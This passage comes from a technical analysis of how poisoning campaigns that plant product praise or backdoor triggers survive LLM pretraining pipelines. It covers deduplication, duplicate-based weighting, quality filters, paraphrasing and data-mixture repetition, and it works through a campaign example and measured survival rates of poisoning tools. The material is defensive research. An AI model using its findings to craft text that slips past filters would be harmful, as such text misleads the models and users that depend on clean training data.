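In the FineWeb2 paper, Penedo and colleagues criticize the fixed weights for two reasons. Clusters are smaller in smaller datasets, so thresholds that suit English may not suit other languages. The weights also favor the most heavily copied documents, which the researchers found to be generally of lower quality.

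### Being copied and being repeated

The experiments above do not separate two possible benefits of duplicates. Frequently copied documents may be better, or a model may gain from reading the same document several times. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities more directly in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They used the 3.8 trillion tokens of DataComp-LM's main dataset, in which sharded deduplication had left many near-duplicates.

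They used several methods to select 138 billion tokens from this dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. They measured each model's average score on 22 tasks and its score on MMLU, where random guessing gets about 25%.

| How they chose the training text | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate globally, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
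| Sample at random, duplicates included | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of documents with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of the documents ranked best by classifier score and duplicate count | 46.1 | 46.0 |

A random sample of this size includes about one document in 28, so few documents appear in it more than once. But a text with 50 copies has roughly an 84% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 4% for a unique text. Global deduplication gives both texts the same chance, and the scores fall. This suggests that the heavily copied documents in this dataset are better than the rest.

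Training on repeated documents did harm. Keeping or dropping whole groups of duplicates, which preserves the full dataset's proportion of duplicates, gave by far the worst scores. Copies of one document take up room that other documents could have used. Duplication was useful here because the number of copies carried information, and the model could benefit from that information without being trained on the copies.

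For their best selection, Fang and colleagues ranked every document by quality-classifier score and by number of duplicates, and used the worse of the two ranks. They took one copy of each document from the top of the list. This works when there is far more text than the model needs. They also tried starting from only 280 billion tokens, with the duplicates left in, and ranking by classifier score alone. In that case, repeating high-scoring documents up to five times worked best.

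The penalty for global deduplication may be smaller in larger models. Fang and colleagues also tried a version of the dataset that Zyphra had deduplicated. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 29.4 on MMLU with Zyphra's version and 42.2 with the original, while a model with 12 billion parameters scored 56.8 and 58.3, respectively.

### How a campaign can imitate the signal

The number of copies is informative because someone usually has to decide to republish a document. For example, a newspaper reprints an agency's article, a university mirrors a manual, or a site owner keeps a page online for ten years. But the size of a cluster of duplicates does not reveal who made the copies. A cluster of 50 could come from 50 editors who each chose to reprint a review, or from one company that posted the review on 50 of its own pages.

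The rule that keeps only documents with at least seven duplicates could remove almost all the pages that oppose the campaign. If the campaign's texts have already passed the DataComp-LM filters, random division into 100 shards would leave about 40 of each text's 50 versions, so all 400 texts would meet the threshold. Most of the 300 independent pages might not. If the Wikipedia article, which other sites often mirror, were the only opposing page with enough copies, the campaign's dose share would be 400 out of 401, or 99.8%. Yet this rule beat random sampling on the 22-task average.

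These studies would not have detected such a failure, because they tested models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, and did not plant any text or check what the models recommend. A weighting scheme could therefore raise every reported score while multiplying the dose of a planted claim. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that the FineWeb2 benchmarks do not measure bias or diversity, and Fang and colleagues warn that repeating or resampling data can contribute to bias.

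### What caps on large clusters limit

Developers who use these weights limit how much they reward duplication. Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* documentation lists a simple set of example weights in which a document from a cluster of 5 to 99 is included 5 times in training and one from a cluster of 100 to 999 is included 8 times. The weight drops back to 1 for clusters of 1,000 or more because the developers assume that very large clusters are of lower quality. They say they did not explore the choice of weights extensively.

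Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, take a similar approach to European Portuguese. They filtered the Portuguese web archive's holdings for 1997 to 2024 with rules, which left 731 million documents, and deduplication within each of the archive's collections reduced these to 148 million. Each remaining document has a weight that rises with the size of its cluster of duplicates, but they cap the weight for very large clusters, which they regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate. The weights are optional metadata that anyone training a model on the corpus can ignore. Vinagre and colleagues suggest that the weights could improve a model, but did not train one to test this.

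Such limits work well against crude repetition. If the campaign had posted a single text 20,000 times, the text would get one reading under the example weights for FineWeb2 and ten under TxT360's. The limits do much less against our actual campaign, because a cluster of 50 is far below the size at which any of the published weights stop rising, and it would get five readings under either set.

TxT360's metadata records both the number of copies of a document and the number of snapshots they came from. One document in the dataset's own example has 166 copies spread over 57 snapshots, as one would expect of a page that has stayed online for years. Fifty copies that all first appear in one snapshot would look quite different. The published weights use only the total number of copies, but a developer could take the spread into account without repeating the deduplication.

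A weight also applies only to documents that pass the filters, and in FineWeb2 the one copy kept from each cluster has to pass them. Near-copies can receive different quality scores, which in one DataComp-LM duplicate cluster cited by Zyphra ranged from about 0.04 to about 0.2. The figure of 2,000 exposures assumes that all 400 campaign texts pass. If only a tenth did, and every opposing page passed with a weight of 1, the campaign would have 200 exposures and a dose share of 40%.

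## Tests of what quality filters let through

The worked example mostly assumes that every campaign text passes the filters. The effect of filtering on the dose share depends on whether *q*, the fraction that passes, is lower for the campaign's pages than for the pages that oppose them. Measured survival rates range from zero to more than 90% across ordinary commercial pages, planted comments and the output of working poisoning tools.

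### Rules that count

A rule-based filter computes a statistic for each page, such as its length or the fraction of its lines that end in punctuation, and discards the page if the statistic falls outside a fixed range. Many pipelines, including FineWeb's, use the rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model in 2021. These limit page length, word length, symbols and repetition, and require a few common English words such as "the" and "with".

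Some rules remove much more text than others. Penedo and colleagues tested the rules behind C4 and found that one of them, which keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark, removed about 30% of all tokens. They left it out and searched for rules that would remove less. They reused their two versions of the late-2013 snapshot, the better one deduplicated on its own and the worse one deduplicated against all later snapshots. They computed more than 50 statistics for both and looked for values that were more common in the worse version.

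This produced 16 candidate rules. The researchers trained models on the output of each and kept three, which drop pages with too little punctuation at the ends of lines, too many repeated lines or too many very short lines. Together they removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. None of them depends on the claims on a page, so a fluent store page and an honest review with the same layout get the same result.

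### How a classifier learns what to keep

Developers train a quality classifier on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. DataComp-LM used fastText, a fast, simple program that scores a text by its words and word pairs. It trained the program on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. The positive examples were instructions with answers, mostly written by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed a set of rules, so many of them were good. DataComp-LM then scored the whole collection and kept the top 10% of documents.

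FineWeb-Edu is the subset of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. To build the classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching grade-school and middle-school students. They then trained a small model to predict those ratings from an embedding of the page, and kept every page whose predicted rating rounded to at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. On pages held out from training, the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both pages wrongly kept and pages wrongly dropped, was 82%, measured against Llama 3's ratings and not people's.

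A classifier can learn any difference between its two sets of examples, including differences its developers never intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier whose positive examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. Its scores depended on document length, even after the researchers removed the long OpenOrca documents. The effect disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the negative examples. The researchers also found that classifiers help mainly by removing poor text, since the text they keep does not closely resemble the positive examples.

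### Advertising and product pages

Promotional writing makes up a sizeable part of the web. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) sorts web text by register, or kind of writing. An automatic classifier labelled 10.8% of the English text "informative persuasion", the class closest to product praise, and 27.1% "informative description". Cleaning removes enough text from some registers that *Register Always Matters* (2025), which compares models trained on different registers, uses a less thoroughly cleaned version of this dataset to get more text from the rarer ones.

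*AboutMe* (2024) measured how ten filters affect different kinds of website. It grouped sites by subject and by whether a person or an organisation ran them, based on their "about" pages. The Gopher rules removed 40% of pages from a group of online stores and 37% from a group concerned with products and quality, but only 19% from legal sites. The researchers read some of the lowest-scoring pages and found lists of product names and specifications that had probably relied on pictures. A 500-word store page written in full sentences would not have this problem.

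The rules removed similar shares of pages from sites run by organisations (28.3%) and individuals (25.9%). If our campaign's pages differed from the independent ones only in who ran the site, the rules would hardly change the dose share.

Classifiers can also remove the text that opposes a campaign. *AboutMe* includes a filter whose positive examples were pages that Wikipedia cites. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 21% of the pages in a group of blogs, where one might expect to find an independent printer review. Another filter also used Wikipedia as its standard but scored pages by how closely their wording resembled Wikipedia's. It penalised a different kind of site, removing 23% of the online-store pages.

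*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) had a language model sort samples from seven finished datasets into 13 categories. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, whose developers relied on rules and deduplication, contained significantly more advertising than the other four, whose developers also used a learned filter. The datasets differ in other ways, so the learned filters may not account for the whole difference.

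A general quality filter may leave more promotional text than a developer wants. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English web dataset, found a lot of promotional text remaining after initial filtering. It then trained a separate classifier on pages that people had labeled as advertisements or not. Such a classifier targets promotion directly, whereas a general quality classifier reduces it only to the extent that promotional pages look different from its positive training examples.

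Much of a quality classifier's effect comes from the topics and formats it favors. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics, which Olmo 3's developers also use, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. Selecting text with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised a small model's average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. Matching only the classifier's proportions of topics and formats, without using its scores to choose individual documents, preserved up to 84% of that gain.

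According to Penedo and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu increases the share of text about education, history and politics and reduces the share about business, entertainment, travel and real estate. It does not favour text about printers. But the filter affects text on both sides of the question, so the dose share need not change.

DataComp-LM's classifier also favours certain formats, but copying its proportions worked considerably less well, so more of its benefit seems to come from choosing among documents of the same kind. Such choices could separate a campaign's pages from independent reviews, if the two read differently.

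### Comments planted on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues measured what happens to a planted claim that makes up only a small part of a page. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they replaced comments in their stored copies of the pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction software and filters that Olmo 3's developers used.

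Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 28.8% passed the rule-based filter, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, so about 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the rates from every stage gives about 0.13% of the pages scanned, although the paper's introduction reports 0.15%.

| Stage | Pages left out of 10,000 |
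|---|---|
| Pages crawled | 10,000 |
| With a comment section | 340 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 244 |
| Page passes the rules | 70 |
| Page passes the language filter | 28 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 13 |

Pages with their natural comments survived filtering slightly more often, at 7.2%, but Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. A small difference makes sense because the filters score the whole page, and a comment of 37.5 words is usually a small part of it. The result is little evidence about campaigns that write entire pages, where the score depends only on the campaign's own text.

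Deduplication did not remove the planted comments, but the sample was a tiny part of one snapshot, so most duplicates of its pages would have been outside it. Deduplicating the whole corpus might have removed some of the pages and the comments in them.

The 0.13% estimate also holds only if a campaign could post on every page with a comment section. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of such pages had a form that did not require an account. If a campaign could use only those, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that the stored page does not show. Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, and they point out that other developers' crawlers and filters could give different results.

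They compare their estimate with Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067% of documents. Their estimate is a fraction of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's share is a fraction of documents in a curated dataset. But the comparison shows that comment sections are not a negligible source of text.

Paid advertisements failed completely as a way to insert text. The stored pages contained no text advertisements, but a crawler that runs a page's scripts might have collected some, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most advertising slots filled, but 76% of them displayed their contents in a separate frame, which the surrounding page's text does not include. About 6% put text into the page itself, but this text was automatic topic links and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

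### Claims that survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters by asking a model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Of 300 pages with a planted claim that one company or product was better than another, 65.3% still contained the claim after paraphrasing.

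Rewriting was much more effective against text that depends on exact wording. A trigger phrase meant to make a model answer harmful requests survived in 6.7% of pages, and strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it removes the strange strings many backdoors depend on but keeps most ordinary claims, which makes it a poor defence against poisoning that doesn't use a trigger.

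Rewriting pages can increase the effective dose. If a developer trains on both the original pages and one rewritten version of each, every 100 surviving pages would give about 165 exposures to the claim. Exposures to counter-evidence would presumably increase too, so the dose share might not change.

### Output from working poisoning tools

In a study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues tested text designed to spoil training data. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to crawlers. It generates new output for every request, and 98% of the 2,000 responses the researchers collected were unique. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 and found a false fact, a programming error or broken logic in 68% of them. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, and it is fluent enough to be more predictable to a small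 language model than typical FineWeb pages.

The researchers rebuilt three public pipelines and ran Poison Fountain's text through them alongside several kinds of genuine text.

| Text | Survived FineWeb's pipeline | Survived C4's pipeline | Survived DataComp-LM's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw crawl, pages identified as English | 33.2% | 46.8% | – |
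| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text was much less likely than the raw crawl's English pages to pass FineWeb's pipeline, and about equally likely to pass C4's. English pages are the fairer comparison because all three pipelines discard other languages. Only 28.1% of the raw crawl is in English, so Poison Fountain's text seems more likely to pass two of the pipelines when it is compared with the whole crawl.

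A single Gopher rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain texts that FineWeb's pipeline removed. The rule does not test accuracy, and it also removed nearly all of the genuine documentation, because documentation is full of numbers and symbols. Of the 158 Poison Fountain texts that annotators had checked, 27 survived the pipeline, and 23 of those (85%) contained errors, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of texts with errors, but it gives no evidence that the pipeline preferentially removed false text.

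When the researchers used only the DataComp-LM pipeline's classifier, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages from the crawl. But the full pipeline kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, because its rules run first and remove most of the documentation-like text that the classifier would have scored highly.

The classifier probably accepts a smaller share of the text that gets past the rules than of the text overall. If it had accepted 42.6% of the 13.0% that survived FineWeb's pipeline, for example, about 5.5% would have remained, rather than 0.1%. The 0.1% is also no evidence that the pipeline detects poison, because it amounts to about one document out of 968, and the same pipeline kept only 1.2% of the pages from FineWeb.

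A classifier's approval can be weak evidence of quality. Another tool, Iocaine, is a tarpit that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. These pages contain titles, metadata, links and strings of words, but no article. On its own, DataComp-LM's classifier scored 89.7% of them above its threshold. The full pipeline removed every page before it reached the classifier, mostly because the language filter did not recognise the text as English.

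Layout alone can determine whether nonsense passes a filter. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format of a third tarpit and filled it with meaningless generated sentences. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of this text in its original format, but 16.4% after they changed one formatting property but not the words.

Some output from these tools has already reached public archives. Six monthly Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026 contain 704 captures of generated pages from three websites that Reddit users had identified, and 564 of them are distinct. All 14 captures of Poison Fountain are distinct, and the 511 captures of a tarpit called Nepenthes contain 495 distinct documents. A homemade tarpit reused a small set of pages, so its 179 captures contain only 55 distinct documents. Exact deduplication would therefore remove most of the homemade tarpit's captures and almost none of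 the others.

The researchers also searched two 2025 snapshots in the released FineWeb dataset and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in those snapshots. Their rebuilt pipeline kept 3% of archived Nepenthes pages, so they would expect about one of the 36 to survive. A single page is weak confirmation, but it suggests that rebuilt pipelines give realistic survival rates.

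Poison Fountain's survival rates show that fluent, false text can pass a widely used set of filtering rules about as often as genuine English pages do. They are not estimates for the product praise in our campaign, because Poison Fountain spreads thousands of unrelated errors rather than repeating one claim, and its documentation style has little in common with a store page.

### Scores that depend on style

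*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether presentation affects a classifier's score when the information stays the same. The researchers had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in an encyclopedic style, then scored both versions. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and it rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Average scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

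These averages are still far below the threshold of 3, so most pages would fail in either style. But the change reversed FineWeb-Edu's decision for about 6% or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures). This is a large effect, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. The experiment relied on a language model to leave the information unchanged, and the model may not always have done so.

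Part of the bias comes from the ratings that the classifier imitates. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three human annotators score each of 100 documents, using the same instructions Llama had received. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most with style, so the gap could be smaller for typical pages.

Quality filtering can multiply the share of text that a classifier scores highly. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports an experiment that mixed benchmark questions into web text and ranked everything by quality score. DataComp-LM's classifier ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would increase their share of the data about 20-fold. This is close to the maximum, because keeping 5% of documents can increase a text's share by at most a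 factor of 1/0.05, or 20. Gaperon's own classifier did not favour the questions so strongly, so developers can avoid this effect by training the classifier differently.

The clearest success for a filter was against text that nobody could mistake for normal writing. An off-the-shelf NVIDIA classifier marked all the texts in *Winter Soldier* as low quality. They are jumbled strings of words and word fragments, which the researchers optimised to push a model's parameters in a chosen direction without trying to keep them readable. *Winter Soldier* also suggests that a filter based on how predictable text is would catch them. Such a filter would be little use against Poison Fountain, whose text is more predictable than ordinary web pages.

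Quality filters respond much more to a page's form than to its truth. They can remove gibberish, keyword lists and bare catalogue pages, including any poison in those forms. A well-written page praising a printer has none of these faults. A filter would need information about the printer or the page's publisher to identify the page as misleading, and the filters tested here use neither.

### Filtering the example campaign

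Suppose the filters keep 10% of the campaign's texts and 50% of the independent pages. Whole-corpus deduplication left 400 campaign texts and 300 independent pages, so 40 and 150 remain after filtering. The Wikipedia article also stays, because developers often take Wikipedia from a separate source that does not go through the web filters. The dose share falls from 57.1% to 40 / 191, or 20.9%.

The same filter achieves much less after a narrower search for near-duplicates.

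| Search for near-duplicates | Campaign pages after filtering | Opposing pages after filtering | Dose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 151 | 93.0% |
| 32 random shards | 1,020 | 151 | 87.1% |
| Ten separate snapshots | 400 | 151 | 72.6% |
| Whole corpus | 40 | 151 | 20.9% |

The survival rates of 10% for the campaign's texts and 50% for the independent pages are assumptions. The dose share depends on their ratio, which here is one to five. None of the studies above compared product praise with independent reviews, but several compared other kinds of text in the same filter. The last column below applies each measured ratio to 400 campaign texts and 301 opposing pages.

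| Texts compared and filter used | Survival rates | Ratio | Dose share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain and English web pages, FineWeb's pipeline | 13.0% and 33.2% | 0.39 | 34% |
| Online-store and legal sites, Gopher rules | 60% and 81% | 0.74 | 50% |
| Pages with planted and natural comments, Olmo 3's filters | 5.5% and 7.2% | 0.76 | 50% |
| Poison Fountain and English web pages, C4's pipeline | 50.8% and 46.8% | 1.09 | 59% |
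| Poison Fountain and English web pages, DataComp-LM's classifier alone | 42.6% and 11.2% | 3.80 | 83% |

Every measured ratio is higher than the assumed 0.2, so a dose share of 20.9% is optimistic for the defender. Crude, repetitive store pages might well have a ratio as low as 0.2, but these comparisons give little reason to expect one that low for fluent text.

Weights based on duplicate counts could also cancel the benefit. TxT360's weights would turn the 40 surviving texts into 200 exposures. If each of the 151 opposing pages appeared only once in training, the dose share would return to 57%.

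## Mixture experiments on repeating Wikipedia and other chosen sources

After deduplication and filtering, 40 campaign texts, 150 independent pages and one Wikipedia article remain in the worked example. The calculation so far assumes that the model trains on each of them once. But developers often repeat sources they value, and a developer worried about planted praise might repeat Wikipedia to try to counter it.

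### From weights to epochs

A training mixture gives each source a weight, which is the fraction of all training tokens that comes from it. If a source contains *S* tokens and the training run uses *T*, a weight of *m* means

epochs = *m* × *T* / *S*

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and took 60% of them from a filtered Common Crawl collection of 410 billion, so the average crawl page appeared 0.44 times in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that Wikipedia had about 3 billion tokens and a weight of 3%, and that it appeared 3.4 times (the rounded figures give 3.0). A Wikipedia article therefore appeared nearly eight times as often as a crawl page. OpenAI accepted a little overfitting to the repeated text in exchange for better training text.

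Other early mixtures also repeated Wikipedia. The Pile, a public dataset from 2020, contains English Wikipedia three times. *LLaMA* (2023) reports training for 2.45 epochs on Wikipedia in 20 languages, but only once on most other text.

| Training data | Wikipedia's weight | Readings per article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile (2020) | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.45 |
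| Olmo 3, main run (2025, includes Wikibooks) | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Giving Wikipedia a weight of a few per cent became impractical as training runs grew, because Wikipedia grew much more slowly. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, a weight of 3% would require training on GPT-3's copy of Wikipedia 200 times.

### Wikipedia in current mixtures

Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pool from which Olmo 3's developers drew their training text, and the main training run gave them little extra weight. The average web page in the pool appeared about 0.55 times in training, compared with 0.7 times for a Wikipedia article. A store page that the quality classifier scored highly could appear seven times, or ten times as often as a Wikipedia article.

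Ettinger and colleagues expected small sources, even valuable ones, to have little effect among trillions of tokens, so they saved them for midtraining, a 100-billion-token run after the main one. Of those tokens, 3 billion were questions and answers that a language model had written from Wikipedia passages. This raised the share of Wikipedia-derived text in the mixture from 0.04% to 3%.

NVIDIA also changes its mixture partway through training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe giving similar weights to sources of similar estimated quality and larger weights to better sources. Both also describe a second phase that uses mainly high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia. For the largest model in the series, NVIDIA made this change after 15 of 20 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Web text, including pages rewritten by a model, still made up about 38% of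 the second phase, down from 49% of the first.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe Soofi S, a model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. They left out medium-quality web text and repeated the best web text and synthetic text two to six times. They trained for 8.4 epochs on one collection of German web pages, the top tenth by a score for educational quality. Academic text and Wikipedia together made up 8.0% of the first phase and 6.4% of the second. The text that developers repeat most is now often web text that a classifier scored highly, which could include pages from a poisoning campaign.

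### What repetition is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to compare repeated text with fresh text. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of times the model trains on them again after the first pass. *D′* is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and its estimated value from the experiments is about 15.

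| Epochs | Equivalent epochs of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 16.0 |

Training on the same text for four epochs is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. Beyond about 16 epochs, further repeats add little. They can even do harm, which the formula leaves out. In some runs with many epochs, such as 44, the error began to rise midway through training.

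These experiments repeated the whole dataset and measured how well the model predicted new text of the same kind. They did not test how a model's output about a printer changes when one article appears ten times among trillions of other training tokens.

Fang and colleagues compared repeating good text with using more text of lower quality. Training for ten epochs on DataComp-LM's strictly filtered main dataset gave better benchmark scores than training for one epoch on the less strictly filtered collection it came from, which was ten times larger. This held for training runs of several sizes.

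The result depended on increasing weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting by pulling a model's parameters towards zero. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens over ten epochs, averaged 48.9 on 22 tasks at the usual setting and 52.3 with the weight decay doubled. One epoch of fresh text from the strict dataset scored 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score, but by less than using the looser collection did. Fang and colleagues caution that when text is much scarcer than computing power, a couple of epochs of the looser collection would probably work better than many epochs of the strict one.

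### Repeating what passes a strict filter

The strict dataset's advantage gives developers a reason to filter strictly and repeat the remaining text. The model then also trains ten times on any planted text that passes the filter.

Suppose a filter keeps a fraction *k* of all text and the developer repeats what remains until it fills the original token budget. The model then trains on each surviving document 1/*k* times. If a fraction *q* of the planted text survives, its dose is multiplied by *q*/*k*. The filter therefore lowers the dose only if planted text passes at a lower rate than text overall. With *k* = 0.1, the dose stays the same if 10% of the planted text passes and quadruples if 40% passes.

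In the worked example, ten epochs of the 40 surviving campaign texts produce 400 exposures, as many as the campaign would have had with no filter and a single epoch. The 150 independent pages get 1,500 exposures, so the dose share remains about 21%. The filter improves the share by increasing exposure to the counter-evidence, without reducing exposure to the planted claim.

### Thresholds in learning

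The amount a model learns may not increase in proportion to the amount of text it trains on. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the wording and order of its sentences varied each time it appeared. The researchers trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then gave each one the start of a sentence, such as one about where a person was born, and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

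A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on a mixture containing 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share and about 80% accuracy at a 40% share.

Longer training did not help below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20% of the text and trained the smaller model for 16 times as long and the larger one for four times as long. Both models still scored near zero, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's training and about 200 times in the larger one's.

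Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces prediction error most. Storing a fact helps only on text about that fact, so if such text is rare, using the same capacity to predict ordinary web text reduces the error more. More training on the same mixture does not change which use is better, so the fact's frequency can matter more than the total number of exposures.

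The threshold frequency falls as models grow, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gains less from learning more of them. Gu and colleagues derive

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where *M* is the model's capacity and *α* describes how quickly its error on web text falls with size. From their measurements of *α*, they predicted an exponent of 1.28. The exponent they observed was 1.15, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using the number of views of a Wikipedia page to estimate how often its subject occurs in web text. Larger models generally answered reliably about less popular subjects.

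The experiment used simple, uniform facts that nothing else in the data contradicted. Gu and colleagues expect less obvious thresholds for a varied source such as Wikipedia as a whole, but they argue that individual facts still have them. If so, dose share can be a poor measure of a campaign's influence. Suppose a model needs 30 exposures to learn any one claim about a printer. With 40 exposures to the campaign's claim and 10 to an opposing article, it might learn only the campaign's claim, although the campaign's share is 80%. A smaller model that needed 100 exposures might learn neither.

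Thresholds also make it risky to choose a mixture by testing tiny models, as Gu and colleagues point out. Olmo 3's developers chose their weights using models with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. Models that small may gain nothing from a little extra Wikipedia text even if the final 32-billion-parameter model would. This may be part of the reason Wikipedia had a low weight in the main run.

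### Finishing the worked example

In the original version of the example, where the model reads each surviving text once, the campaign's effective dose is

20,000 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 40

The remaining choice is how often the model reads the Wikipedia article.

| Readings of the article | Dose share with 150 independent pages | Dose share with no independent pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 97.6% |
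| 10 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 40 | 17.4% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 13.8% | 28.6% |

With 150 independent pages in the data, ten readings of the article hardly change the campaign's share of the exposures. They lower it much more when the article is the only opposing text, but the campaign still supplies 80%. If repeated readings of a single article lost value as in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, ten readings would count as 7.8, and the campaign's share would be about 84%.

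The table can also show how many more texts a campaign needs when Wikipedia is upweighted. If the article goes from one reading to ten, the campaign needs about 42 surviving texts instead of 40 to keep its original share if the independent pages exist, and 400 if they do not. Upweighting therefore makes a campaign much harder only on subjects that few other people have written about.

Those are also the subjects Wikipedia is most likely to lack. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so it has no article about a printer released after that. An article that only lists a printer's specifications would not counter the campaign either.

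Repeating high-scoring web pages can matter far more than repeating Wikipedia. Suppose all 40 campaign texts fall in the best quality band and get seven readings each, as Olmo 3's rules allow, while the independent pages get one each and the article gets 0.7. The campaign then accounts for 280 of about 431 exposures, or 65%. If instead the independent pages were in the best band and the campaign's texts got one reading each, the campaign's share would be under 4%.

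### Making a trusted article count for more

Other websites copy Wikipedia articles, and those copies can add to the counter-evidence. The benefit is limited because the loose deduplication that keeps these copies also keeps the campaign's near-copies. With 32 random shards, the campaign had 1,020 pages left after filtering and a share of 87.1%. If 50 other sites had copied the article, about 25 copies would have survived deduplication. Even if all of them had passed the filters, the campaign's share would have fallen only to 85.3%.

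Rewriting can produce many more exposures than copying. Droste and colleagues used the German portion of SYNTH, a dataset of 79.6 million texts generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. That is an average of more than 1,300 texts per article. If the article in the example were one of them and a tenth of its texts favoured the rival printer, those texts would outnumber the campaign's 40 by three to one. But most Wikipedia articles are not in the dataset.

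Shorter rewrites can help by stating a fact more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, each with ten paraphrases. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was 10% biographies. Without increasing that share, they included bare entries giving a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these entries had a tenth as many tokens as the full biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts as without them. At three tenths, it learned about 20 times as many.

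Evidence on placing trusted text late in training is mixed. NVIDIA had a language model write factual questions from Wikipedia statements and added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a test run. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. NVIDIA did not compare this run with one that added the same questions earlier, so the gain may have come from the questions themselves rather than from their late placement.

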